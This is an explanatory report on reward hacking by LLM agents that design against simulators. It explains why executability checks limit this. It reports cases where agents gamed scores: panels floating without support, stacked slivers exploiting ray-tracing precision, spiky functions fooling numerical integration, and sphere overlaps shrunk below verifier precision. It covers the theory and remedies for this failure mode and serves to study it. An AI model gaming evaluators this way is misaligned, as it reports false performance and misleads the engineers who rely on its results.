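# Reward hacking by LLM agents that design against simulators, and how executability constraints limit it

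## How an LLM agent designs with a simulator

An LLM agent is a large language model that calls tools in a loop and uses the results to choose its next step. To design with a simulator, the agent proposes a part, circuit, machine or plan, and the simulator computes how it would behave. A scoring script turns that behaviour into one number, the simulation metric, and the agent tries again for a higher one. A higher number often means a better design, but sometimes nobody could build, run or use the highest-scoring design. One common response is to make the score depend on executability, which means that a computer can parse and run the design and that someone could build it under the constraints of the field.

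Loops of this kind are already common. *NeutronGym* (2026), which has agents design neutron instruments, describes the approach as "no longer new" and cites agents that design photonic devices and optical systems. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-6 Astra reshape a magnesium stent by setting about 1,650 geometric values, with a limit of fifteen simulations.

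### One round of the loop

The steps are easiest to follow in a simple example. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BesiegeField, a testbed built on the computer game Besiege. Players of the game assemble machines from standard blocks, and its physics engine runs them. One of the testbed's tasks is to throw a boulder as far as possible.

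The agent starts with the task in words, a description of the scene, and a library of 27 blocks, including beams, hinges, wheels, springs, ballast, a motorised rotating block, a container, and the boulder. The agent does not control timing. Every machine first settles under gravity, then its powered parts switch on according to a fixed schedule, so differences in score come mainly from the structure.

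The agent submits a short program. Each entry adds one block and specifies its type, its number, the earlier block it attaches to, and the face of attachment. In a typical attempt, the agent lays a wide base, puts the rotating block on top, fixes a log to that block as a throwing arm, and adds a container at the far end with the boulder inside. Designs take other forms in other loops. The stent agent writes values for a CAD model (computer-aided design, the software engineers use to draw parts). An agent for control engineering might submit controller code, and one that plans experiments might submit an ordered list of steps.

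Before any physics runs, the program must pass an executability check, which tests whether the design is executable. BesiegeField automatically checks that the text decodes into a complete list of blocks whose parents exist, and then that the blocks fit together without severe overlaps. A machine that fails scores zero, and a rule like this is called a gate. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model of 2025, submitted eight throwing machines, all eight decoded and five fitted together.

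The physics engine then simulates the remaining designs and logs the position, speed and condition of every block. For throwing tasks, the agent receives the boulder's maximum distance and height, and its position every 0.2 seconds. The agent can also request other data, such as the orientation of one block over one interval. It then edits the program and submits it again.

Gemini's five valid machines began with a mean score of 8.49. Revising them without simulation results left the mean at 8.18, while revising them with results raised it to 15.73 and the best machine's score to 18.19. The language model also mattered, since a baseline that made random legal edits and kept whatever scored best never got past 5.69. Zhang and colleagues also found that a description of the motion helps more than a score alone, because a score can rank two machines but often does not show which joint was at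 fault.

The same chain of parsing, simulating and scoring works for more conventional engineering. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents 101 design tasks from nine engineering fields. For each task, a script extracts the design from the model's answer, tests it using methods such as circuit simulation or structural analysis, and returns a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100 and a log.

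### Search and reinforcement learning

A score can shape the next proposal in two ways. In search, the model's weights (the numbers in the network that determine its behaviour) stay fixed, and designs are kept or discarded based on their scores. In reinforcement learning, the score is used to change the weights.

The simplest search generates many designs and keeps the best. Most systems also return good designs to the model for revision. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of candidate programs. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, a language model writes variants, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the model uses some of the higher-scoring programs to write the next generation. BesiegeField instead uses a tree search. The model writes up to four valid edits to a promising machine, the simulator scores each one, and the search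 selects which machine to edit next. At the end, the search returns the best machine and leaves the model unchanged. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, compare such a model to a student who "can never internalize the new ideas behind the assignment".

For the reinforcement learning of language models, one widely used method is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation:

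$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, while limiting how far the model moves at each step and how far it drifts from a reference copy. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO avoids training this network by using the group's average instead, so, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the others in its group.

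Suppose the group is eight throwing machines. Six fail the check and score 0, and the other two score 4 and 12. (These figures are invented, but a failure rate of about three in four is realistic for a small model on this task.) The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so each failure gets an advantage of −0.5, the machine that scored 4 gets +0.5, and the one that scored 12 gets +2.5. The best machine would get the same +2.5 whether its score came from a sound catapult or from a flaw in the physics engine.

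Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, on 9,982 valid machines from Gemini, then trained it with GRPO. In samples of 50 throwing machines, the best score rose from 2.41 for the original model to 7.14 for the trained one. The mean rose from 0.06 to 0.14, but this change is hard to interpret because nearly every machine scored zero. Both samples contained 11 valid machines. The training mostly refined the kinds of machine the model already built and seldom produced a new mechanism.

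Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, whereas a designer usually needs one excellent design. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built TTT-Discover around that difference. It trains the model on a single problem while it searches for a solution, favours the highest-scoring attempts over the average, and starts new attempts from a store of earlier solutions. A run takes 50 training steps of 512 attempts each and costs around $500. An attempt that fails the validity checks earns a reward of 0.

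It is not settled whether an agent does better by updating its weights or by keeping them fixed. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that search with fixed weights and an added memory beat weight updates on five tasks, and needed over 80% less computation in one direct comparison. Some designs mix the two approaches. *HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) freezes the problem-solving model and trains a second model to write the first one's prompts, tools and working procedures.

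A flaw in the score has different effects depending on whether the agent uses search or reinforcement learning. If a search settles on a bad design, an engineer can find it in the list of candidates, delete it and run the search again. Reinforcement learning instead encodes a preference for such designs in the model's weights, and Ma and colleagues point out that individual changes there are difficult to isolate. The preference may well carry over into later designs.

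### Reward hacking and specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The specification can be a sentence of instructions, a set of tests or a formula. Reward hacking is the narrower case in which an agent gets a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the intended task. Usage is loose, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists both among several synonymous or closely related terms.

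Wang and colleagues also put the flaw into symbols. For a task $x$ and an answer $y$, let $r^*(x,y)$ be the value the developers actually care about, which nobody can observe directly, and let $\tilde r(x,y)$ be the reward that the scoring computes. The proxy gap is

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y).$$

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation systematically moves the model towards answers that maximise $\tilde r$ while making $r^*$ worse. A gap between $\tilde r$ and $r^*$ is not enough by itself, since almost every score is a simplification.

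The boulder task shows how easily this could happen. If $\tilde r$ is the distance the boulder travels, an agent can score well by building a cart that drives the boulder across the field instead of throwing it. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues put a wall around the building area, and in the reinforcement learning runs a machine received no reward unless the boulder rose above 3 metres. The score in those runs was the boulder's greatest height multiplied by its greatest distance, so a machine needed both to score well.

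Neither definition requires intent, and some of the best-known early cases came from evolutionary algorithms, which have none. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that in 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for average ground speed and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. It also describes GenProg, a program-repair system that "fixed" a faulty sorting program by making it always return an empty list. The tests accepted this because an empty list is never out of order. The empty list is a degenerate design, meaning a trivial one that passes the checks without serving the purpose.

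### Four levels of executability

The word "executable" covers at least four demands, and passing a check for one of them says fairly little about the next.

The weakest requirement is that the design parses. A BesiegeField program that attaches a beam to block 12 fails this requirement if there is no block 12.

Next, the design has to run in the simulator. A well-formed program can still put two beams in the same place, so the game cannot load the machine. CAD programs have the same problem. *Zero-to-CAD* (2026) checks geometry separately from code execution, because code that runs without an error can still produce a solid that intersects itself.

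A design must also meet physical and manufacturing constraints. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles* (2026) gives the example of a pocket with sharp internal corners, which no rotating milling cutter can produce. It also flags a hole 5 mm wide and 30 mm deep, which a drill can make but which goes against recommended machining practice. *MUSE* (2026), a benchmark for multi-part CAD, gives the further examples of zero-thickness surfaces and internal cavities that a cutting tool cannot reach.

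Some of these faults depend on the workshop. *BenDFM* (2026), a dataset on sheet-metal bending, separates parts that no machine could make by the chosen process from parts that a particular set of machines and tools cannot make. An agent cannot identify the second kind from the geometry alone, because it also needs a description of the workshop.

Many CAD programs run without producing a buildable part. In *CADEngBench*, Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026) collected 2,400 CAD programs from eight models, most of them released in 2025. Of these programs, 1,030 ran and produced a valid solid, but only 432 also met the stated dimensions and features and a few simple manufacturing limits. Newer models presumably do better, but the two checks would still measure different things. The manufacturing limits are also rough: CADEngBench allows a hole to be eight times as deep as it is wide, so the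 5 mm by 30 mm hole would pass. Singh and colleagues describe these tests as general geometry screens, not as certification.

The last demand is that the design works in the real world. A bracket milled exactly to the drawing can still crack after a month of vibration that nobody simulated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BesiegeField leaves out material properties, manufacturing processes, tolerances, safety margins and cost, so even its best catapult has only been shown to parse and run. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) notes that CAD benchmarks also rarely assess whether anyone can build and use the part.

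Executability checks at these levels would catch only some of the early failures. A program that returns an empty list parses and runs without crashing, and a tall, rigid body is easy to build and would fall over in reality too. Sims and the testers of GenProg could have required executability and got much the same results, because the fault lay in what they measured. A suitable check would, however, reject a design with overlapping beams or an unreachable cavity, whatever its score.

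## Why optimisation favours designs that cannot be executed

A little notation shows where the trouble comes from. Let $X$ be the set of all designs that an agent can submit. For a design $x$, the simulated score $S(x)$ is the number that the scoring script returns, and the true value $V(x)$ is what the design would be worth once someone had built it and put it to use. The executable set $E$ holds the designs that parse, run and meet the physical and manufacturing constraints. Nobody can use a design outside $E$, so $V(x) = 0$ there. ($S$ and $V$ correspond to $\tilde r$ and $r^*$ in the notation of Wang and colleagues.)

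The engineer wants the design in $E$ with the highest true value, but the agent looks for the design in $X$ with the highest score:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in E} V(x), \qquad \hat x = \arg\max_{x \in X} S(x).$$

The simulator scores designs outside $E$, and it also misjudges some designs inside $E$. These are separate problems, and an executability check can only address the first.

### Scores for designs that nobody can build

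Engineers encountered this problem long before LLM agents existed. In *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, Le Digabel and Wild (2015) classify constraints partly by whether the simulator's output is still meaningful when a design violates them. Violating an unrelaxable constraint makes the output meaningless. The output remains meaningful if the constraint is relaxable, such as a budget or a weight limit, so the predicted performance of an over-budget design may still be correct.

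Some simulators guard against meaningless cases. *solar* (2024), which models a solar thermal power plant, does not run if a tube's inner diameter exceeds its outer diameter. Hidden constraints, which nobody wrote into the problem, are harder to handle. Violating one usually causes a crash, but Le Digabel and Wild point out that a violation can also go unnoticed. The earliest case they found is a condenser design problem from 1967. After computing a design, the engineers had to check that its Reynolds number, which describes the flow, was high enough for their equations to apply. Without that check, they could have got an ordinary-looking result for a design to which the equations did not apply.

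Unbuildable designs also tend to score highest. Searching a larger set can never lower the best score, so $\max_{X} S \geq \max_{E} S$, and the executability constraint is often what limits the score. If the score rewards low weight, thinning a bracket's wall keeps improving the score, even when the wall becomes too thin for any machine to produce. Engineers also tend to calibrate simulators on things that exist, so they rarely have measurements to compare $S$ with outside $E$.

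Inside $E$ the damage is limited if the simulator's error is. Suppose that $S(x)$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from $V(x)$ for designs in $E$, and let $\hat x_E$ be the highest-scoring of them. Then

$$V(\hat x_E) \;\geq\; S(\hat x_E) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; S(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; V(x^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

If the simulator is accurate to within 5 points, the engineer therefore loses at most 10 points. There is no such limit on the loss from a design outside $E$, which is worth 0 however high its score.

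### An example with four designs

| Design | Simulated score | True value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | buildable |
| B | 75 | 70 | buildable |
| C | 300 | 0 | nobody can build it |
| D | 90 | 40 | buildable, but the simulator is wrong about it |

An unrestricted agent returns C, which is worthless. If an executability check removes C, the agent returns D, which is worth 40. This is better, but the agent still misses B, which is worth 70. The simulator ranks the three remaining designs D, B, A, but their true order is B, A, D.

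A stricter executability check would not help, because D parses, runs and can go to the workshop. Avoiding the loss requires simulating D more accurately or testing it. The bound above is also too loose to be much help. The error on D is 50 points, so the bound allows a loss of up to 100 points, but the actual loss is 30.

### When a score is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when anyone can safely optimise one reward function as a stand-in for another. Their answer concerns policies, meaning rules that assign probabilities to actions. A language model fits this description. In the usual formulation, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the model itself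 is the policy. A model that writes designs therefore produces each design $x$ with some probability $\pi(x)$, and its expected score and expected true value are

$$J_S(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,S(x), \qquad J_V(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,V(x).$$

In these terms, $S$ and $V$ are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_S(\pi) < J_S(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_V(\pi) > J_V(\pi').$$

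In words, a change of policy can raise the score and lower the value. If no such pair exists, $S$ and $V$ are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because it never reverses the true order. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

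Their main theorem shows how rare the safe cases are. It applies to any set of policies with volume, meaning one that contains a region where the probabilities can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, $S$ and $V$ are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or if one of them is constant, and so useless as a guide. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) The set of all policies has volume, and so does the set of nearly optimal ones, so ignoring bad policies does not help.

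A simulator that ranks every design correctly can still misrank policies that mix designs, which is why the theorem is so strong. If a fifth design, F, has a score of 88 and a true value of 84, the simulator ranks A, B and F correctly. A policy that always submits B has an expected score of 75 and an expected value of 70, while one that submits A or F on a coin flip has an expected score of 74 and an expected value of 72. The second policy is better but scores lower. When the agent can mix designs freely, ruling out every such reversal requires $S$ to equal $V$ up to a change of scale and starting point, and hardly any simulator meets that standard.

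This matters more for reinforcement learning, which adjusts probabilities, than for a search that returns a single design. An engineer who picks the top scorer from A, B and F gets F, the right answer. This fits Skalse and colleagues' finding that finite sets of policies allow useful unhackable pairs, for example when a score treats two policies as tied and ranks the rest correctly.

They conclude that anyone who optimises a reward must prevent hacking either by limiting the policies or by controlling the optimisation. An executability constraint limits the policies, because it excludes every policy that gives a design outside $E$ a positive probability. A gate instead gives such designs a score of zero, which has much the same effect in a search that returns the top scorer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) proves that shrinking the set of policies can never enlarge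 the worst overestimate within it. In the four-design example, removing C reduces the largest overestimate from 300 points to 50.

The theorem also applies within $E$. An agent restricted to $E$ can still mix the remaining designs in any proportion, so $S$ and $V$ are hackable on $E$ unless they rank all such mixtures the same way or one of them is constant. They rank B and D in opposite orders, so they are hackable on $E$.

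*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) objects to constraints more generally, arguing that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints. This seems right for a constraint such as "the design must be safe". Executability is a more favourable case, because a rule about tube diameters is much easier to write down than the full value of a power plant, and an engineer can verify the rule without knowing $V$.

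### Later work on the theorem

The 2022 theorem concerns a wrong reward in a correctly described world. With a simulator, the engineer more often measures the right thing, such as the distance a boulder travels, in a world whose physics is slightly wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the result to this case. It compares two models of how the world moves from one state to the next, and calls them exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. On any set of policies with volume, two such models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies as equal.

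The same paper corrects the result on finite sets, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any score that is not constant must rank one above the other, so two such scores either agree completely or reverse the order. When the simulator's physics is wrong, even the corrected conditions do not guarantee a useful, unexploitable pair, as a counterexample in the paper shows. An engineer who cuts the options down to a short list therefore has no general assurance that a usable but imperfect simulator exists for that list.

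The paper does offer a guarantee against large reversals. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state. No two policies change places by more than $\varepsilon$ in both worlds as long as the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

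With an error of 1% and a tolerance of 1 point, this comes to 11 steps. At 100 steps, the same error allows reversals of about 50 points out of a possible 100. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, so it does not apply directly to a continuous physics engine, but it is a reason to distrust long simulations more than short ones.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition of hackability "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often harm occurs when imperfect rewards are optimised increasingly hard in small artificial environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The paper explains this by treating the possible policies as points in a many-sided solid. Training moves the policy in the direction of the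 proxy reward until it reaches a face of the solid. It then has to turn and follow the face, and the new direction sometimes lowers the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the strict definition with one that compares against a base policy, such as current practice. The score must correlate with the true value under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the score produces a lower expected true value than the base policy does. In this report's notation, the condition stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) is $J_V(\pi^*_S) < J_V(\pi_{\text{base}})$, where $\pi^*_S$ is the policy with the highest expected score.

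Suppose that an engineer's usual practice yields A and B equally often, for an average value of 65. The score tracks the value well on those two designs. By this definition, an agent hacks the score if it returns C (worth 0), or if it returns D (worth 40) after a check removes C. The executability constraint therefore fails even this less strict standard in the example. Laidlaw and colleagues propose to penalise the agent for straying from the base policy. They prove that this gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, but it also keeps the agent close to familiar designs.

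### Longer searches find rarer flaws

Suppose now that an agent makes $N$ proposals and returns the one with the highest score. A share $q$ of its proposals are invalid, and every invalid design outscores every valid one. The winner is valid only if all $N$ proposals are, which happens with probability $(1-q)^N$, so

$$P(\text{the winner is invalid}) = 1 - (1-q)^N.$$

With $q = 1\%$, this is 9.6% for 10 proposals, 63% for 100 and 87% for 200. The stent agent's budget of fifteen simulations would give 14%, and the 512 attempts in one training step of TTT-Discover would give 99.4%. A spot check of ten designs can easily miss a flaw that affects one proposal in a hundred, but that flaw determines the result of most searches with a hundred or more proposals.

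The calculation assumes that nothing screens the proposals before the final choice, that the proposals are independent, and that $q$ stays constant. Real loops often break the last two assumptions. In an evolutionary system like AlphaEvolve, one invalid winner can lead to more, and reinforcement learning raises $q$ directly by rewarding invalid designs. Repetition has the opposite effect, because a model that repeats itself makes fewer than $N$ distinct attempts.

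The assumption that matters most is that invalid designs always outscore valid ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, drop it. They study a language model that writes $n$ answers to a problem and returns the one that a reward model scores highest, and they treat the choice as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means $\mu_c, \mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c, \sigma_w$ for correct and wrong answers, the means decide small contests and the spreads decide large ones. When wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, accuracy rises at first and later falls. The best wrong answer catches up after roughly $n^\star$ attempts, where

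$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores across their settings, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a large sample can therefore select a wrong one.

The same reasoning applies to designs. If valid designs average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and invalid ones average 45 with a standard deviation of 10, the formula puts the crossover at about 90 proposals. But this formula ignores how common each group is. Yano and colleagues also give a version that includes the shares, which moves the crossover to about 320,000 proposals if only 1% are invalid. The steep figures above therefore apply to flaws like design C, where the score is far beyond anything a valid design can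 reach, and invalid designs with ordinary scores are much less of a threat.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach a similar conclusion about the error $S - V$. If value and error are independent and normally distributed, and value has four times the variance of error, then about 80% of each extra point of score is real value, however far the search goes. If very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, the true value can fall to its minimum as the score rises. Unbuildable designs are a likely source of such errors.

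In a small example by Wahi, such a search first raises the expected true reward and then lowers it. There are five possible outputs, and the highest-scoring one has a probability of 0.5% and a true reward of only 0.10. One random draw has an expected true reward of 0.31. Picking the best-scoring of eight draws raises this to 0.68, but picking from a hundred lowers it to 0.29, and with more draws it eventually falls to 0.10. Stopping at eight would be ideal, but in practice nobody sees the true reward, so nobody knows when to stop.

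Experiments with real agents suggest the same, although the agents wrote code or moved through text worlds rather than using engineering simulators. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests to pass and withheld other tests that combined the same features. The gap between the two pass rates stayed above zero however many search steps the agents took, and it often grew among the worst cases. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters widened the gap between the reward the agents could see and a hidden safety measure.

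Skalse and colleagues also name a second remedy, which is to limit the optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall in true reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study far more powerful agents and prove that, under the conditions they set, the right limit on capability avoids disaster and still yields valuable results. But a shorter search also finds fewer good designs.

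An executability check lets the engineer search for longer at the same risk. Suppose it catches 95% of the invalid designs in the example with $q = 1\%$. One proposal in 2,000 is then invalid and undetected, so the risk reaches 63% after 2,000 proposals instead of 100. More searching cannot make up for the 5% that the check misses. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that when a model keeps trying until an imperfect test accepts its answer, extra attempts do not make a wrong acceptance less likely, which caps accuracy at any budget. When an agent instead returns the top-scoring design, extra proposals make a wrong acceptance more likely, because each one is another chance to find an invalid design that the check misses.

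## Designs that exploit missing physics and numerical error

A simulator can overrate a design because it omits some of the physics or miscalculates the physics it includes. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), a team from Google Research and Harvard, encountered both problems in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. They used an LLM-driven search to design solar structures that rise from a roof instead of lying flat on it, and the first high-scoring designs violated the laws of physics.

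### The task and the score

A solar panel lying flat collects little direct light when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, the sun is about 20° above the horizon, and the panel collects roughly a third of the direct light it would collect if it faced the sun. In 2012, Bernardi and co-authors proposed three-dimensional structures that take up the same area of roof, including an "open cube" with solar cells on its floor and four walls. Brenner and colleagues wanted to design a structure that outperformed the cube.

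The team started by giving the 2012 paper to Antigravity, Google's coding agent. Antigravity found the original simulation code on GitHub, got it running and reproduced the results for the flat panel and the cube. It also found several small errors, including one in the refraction of light on its second bounce, and the team corrected them before the search began.

A design in this study is a list of triangles, each of them a one-sided solar panel, inside a box above a flat roof. The simulator works through 21 June 2011 in steps of six minutes. At each step it divides the panels into small cells and traces a ray from the centre of every cell towards the sun. If the ray hits another panel, the cell is in shadow. The power from panel $k$ is

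$$P_k = T(\theta)\, I \cos\theta \; A_k\, \eta,$$

where $I$ is the strength of the sunlight, $\theta$ is the angle at which it strikes the panel, $T(\theta)$ is the share that enters the panel instead of reflecting off it, $A_k$ is the area in sunlight, and $\eta = 0.12$ is the efficiency of the cells. The simulator also follows reflected light for one bounce. The score is the total energy over the day.

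The search system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), edits code instead of coordinates. A language model reads a program that generates the triangles, along with its design's score, and writes a modified program, which becomes a new branch of the search tree. This lets the model replace a cube with an accordion fold in one step, which a method that only adjusts the cube's dimensions could never do.

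### Floating panels

The first search found designs about four times as productive as a flat panel. In the best of them, panels hung unsupported about 10 metres above the roof, and at some angles light passed underneath. The simulator did not model gravity, and the score did not require panels to be supported.

Antigravity identified this exploit and proposed the repair, which treats the structure as a graph where two panels are neighbours if they share a corner. The check starts from the panels that touch the ground and moves from neighbour to neighbour until it finds no new ones. If it has not reached every panel, some are floating, and the design takes a heavy penalty. The check converts corner coordinates to integers before comparing them, so that tiny rounding differences do not separate panels that are meant to touch.

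This check is a crude substitute for structural engineering. It passes a large roof that meets a wall at a single corner, although the roof would fall down. It treats a panel as floating if the panel leans against the middle of another one without sharing a corner.

Missing supports probably do not explain the whole fourfold yield either. By the study's sunlight formula, all the direct light entering a box as tall as it is wide on that day is about 2.6 times what a flat panel on its floor absorbs. The rest must have come from an optical error or from panels outside the box. Brenner and colleagues report designs that placed panels beyond the box to escape the shade, and in their published prompt they warn the model that any coordinate outside the box will result in a score of zero.

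### Slivers and stacks

With the connection check in place, ERA again found high-scoring designs, this time with slivers less than a millimetre wide and panels stacked almost on top of one another. In reality, the top panel would shade the ones below. Because the ray tracer calculates with a limited number of digits, it failed to detect a panel when the gap was small enough. Rays then passed through solid material, and several panels collected the same sunlight.

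The connection check cannot catch this because it tests which panels touch, and the error is in how the simulator handles light between them. A stack of panels can share corners with a wall that stands on the ground, so the check reaches every panel. A full structural analysis would miss the slivers for the same reason. The repair had to deal with the optics, and the paper's conclusion mentions penalties for overlapping panels.

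An engineer could keep part of the floating-panel idea by adding poles and accepting a little extra shade. The stack of slivers offers no gain to keep, because its extra energy never existed.

Brenner and colleagues credit Antigravity with noticing the floating panels, but say only that "closer examination" exposed the slivers. In their general procedure, Antigravity and the human expert running the search inspect the results together, so a person took part in detection throughout.

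### What survived the repairs

| Design | Area limit (multiples of the base) | Energy over the day (mW·h) | Relative to flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1012.3 | 1.00 |
| "High Table" | 3 | 2011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube (2012) | 5 | 2265.3 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity | 5 | 2330.5 | 2.30 |
| "Tilted Waffle" | 20 | 2314.1 | 2.29 |

The best new design, a south-facing cavity with a central divider to catch low morning and evening sun, beats the human one by 2.9% at equal area. The High Table, which has an east wall, a west wall and a flat roof, collects 88.8% of the cube's energy with 40% less material. That may be the more useful result, since a structure's cost depends heavily on its panel area.

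The floating design scored about 4 on the scale in the last column, so the best design to survive the repairs has a little over half its yield. That gap is large whichever limit on panel area applied to the floating design, but the comparison is inexact because the study doesn't state that limit. The study's general description caps panel area at twice the base, while the final searches allowed three, five or twenty times the base. If the floating design kept to the cap of two, it used less material than any of the structures that replaced it. If it had no cap, the closest comparison is the Tilted Waffle, at 2.29.

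(The energies are oddly small for a roof 20 metres across. By the formula above, a flat panel with this output would be about 3.5 cm square, so the figures seem to describe a small model. The optics do not depend on scale, and the ratios stand.)

The Tilted Waffle's lower yield may show only that the search missed the best design. The south-facing cavity also satisfies a limit of twenty times the base, so the last search should have found a design that yields at least as much, unless it required every design to use all fifty panels. Brenner and colleagues instead take the lower yield as a hint of a physical ceiling, because closely packed panels shade one another.

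### Numerical evaluators in mathematics

A scoring program needs no physics to have this weakness. AlphaEvolve met it in pure mathematics. One problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* asks for a function $f$ that overlaps as much as possible with every shifted copy of itself, up to a shift of 1. For non-negative functions, the score is

$$\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \frac{\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2}.$$

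Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. AlphaEvolve could submit any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically by sampling the function at a finite number of points. Such estimates can be wrong if, for example, the function has narrow spikes, because its values at the sample points can be quite different from its values in between. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because its integrals were estimated inaccurately.

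To fix this, the mathematicians recommend accepting only step functions with steps of a fixed width. The integrals then become finite sums, and the smallest overlap always occurs at a whole number of steps or at an end of the range, so a computer can find the score without sampling. They did not go back to this problem, but the same restriction worked on several related ones. Restricting the functions is better than patching against one spiky function because it removes the approximation that every such function relied on.

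Rounding error is harder to get rid of. The kissing number problem asks how many unit spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents compete and collaborate on open problems, scores an arrangement in 11 dimensions by adding up the overlaps:

$$C = \sum_{i<j} \max(0,\; 2 - d_{ij}),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of spheres $i$ and $j$. A valid arrangement has $C = 0$. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so it rounds a distance of $2 - 10^{-20}$ to exactly 2 and reports no overlap.

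Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) reports that in April 2026 one agent submitted a promising arrangement of spheres that overlapped slightly. Other agents kept shrinking the overlaps until the verifier's arithmetic was no longer precise enough, and the staff had to improve it overnight. The verifier now uses 80 digits. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents reduced the loss to about $10^{-50}$, which 80-digit arithmetic can still detect.

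Using more digits only lowers the threshold for detecting an overlap, and an overlap of $10^{-90}$ could still pass the new verifier. An agent solved the problem by changing the design. It noticed that most of the inner products between the spheres' coordinate vectors were close to whole numbers, and adjusted the arrangement until they were exactly whole. This gave a provably valid set of 594 spheres, one more than the record, and agents later reached 604. This episode does not seem like cheating, since the invalid arrangement was a step towards a valid one. Still, Bianchi and colleagues report that they often had to strengthen their verifiers against invalid solutions, numerical instability and overflow.

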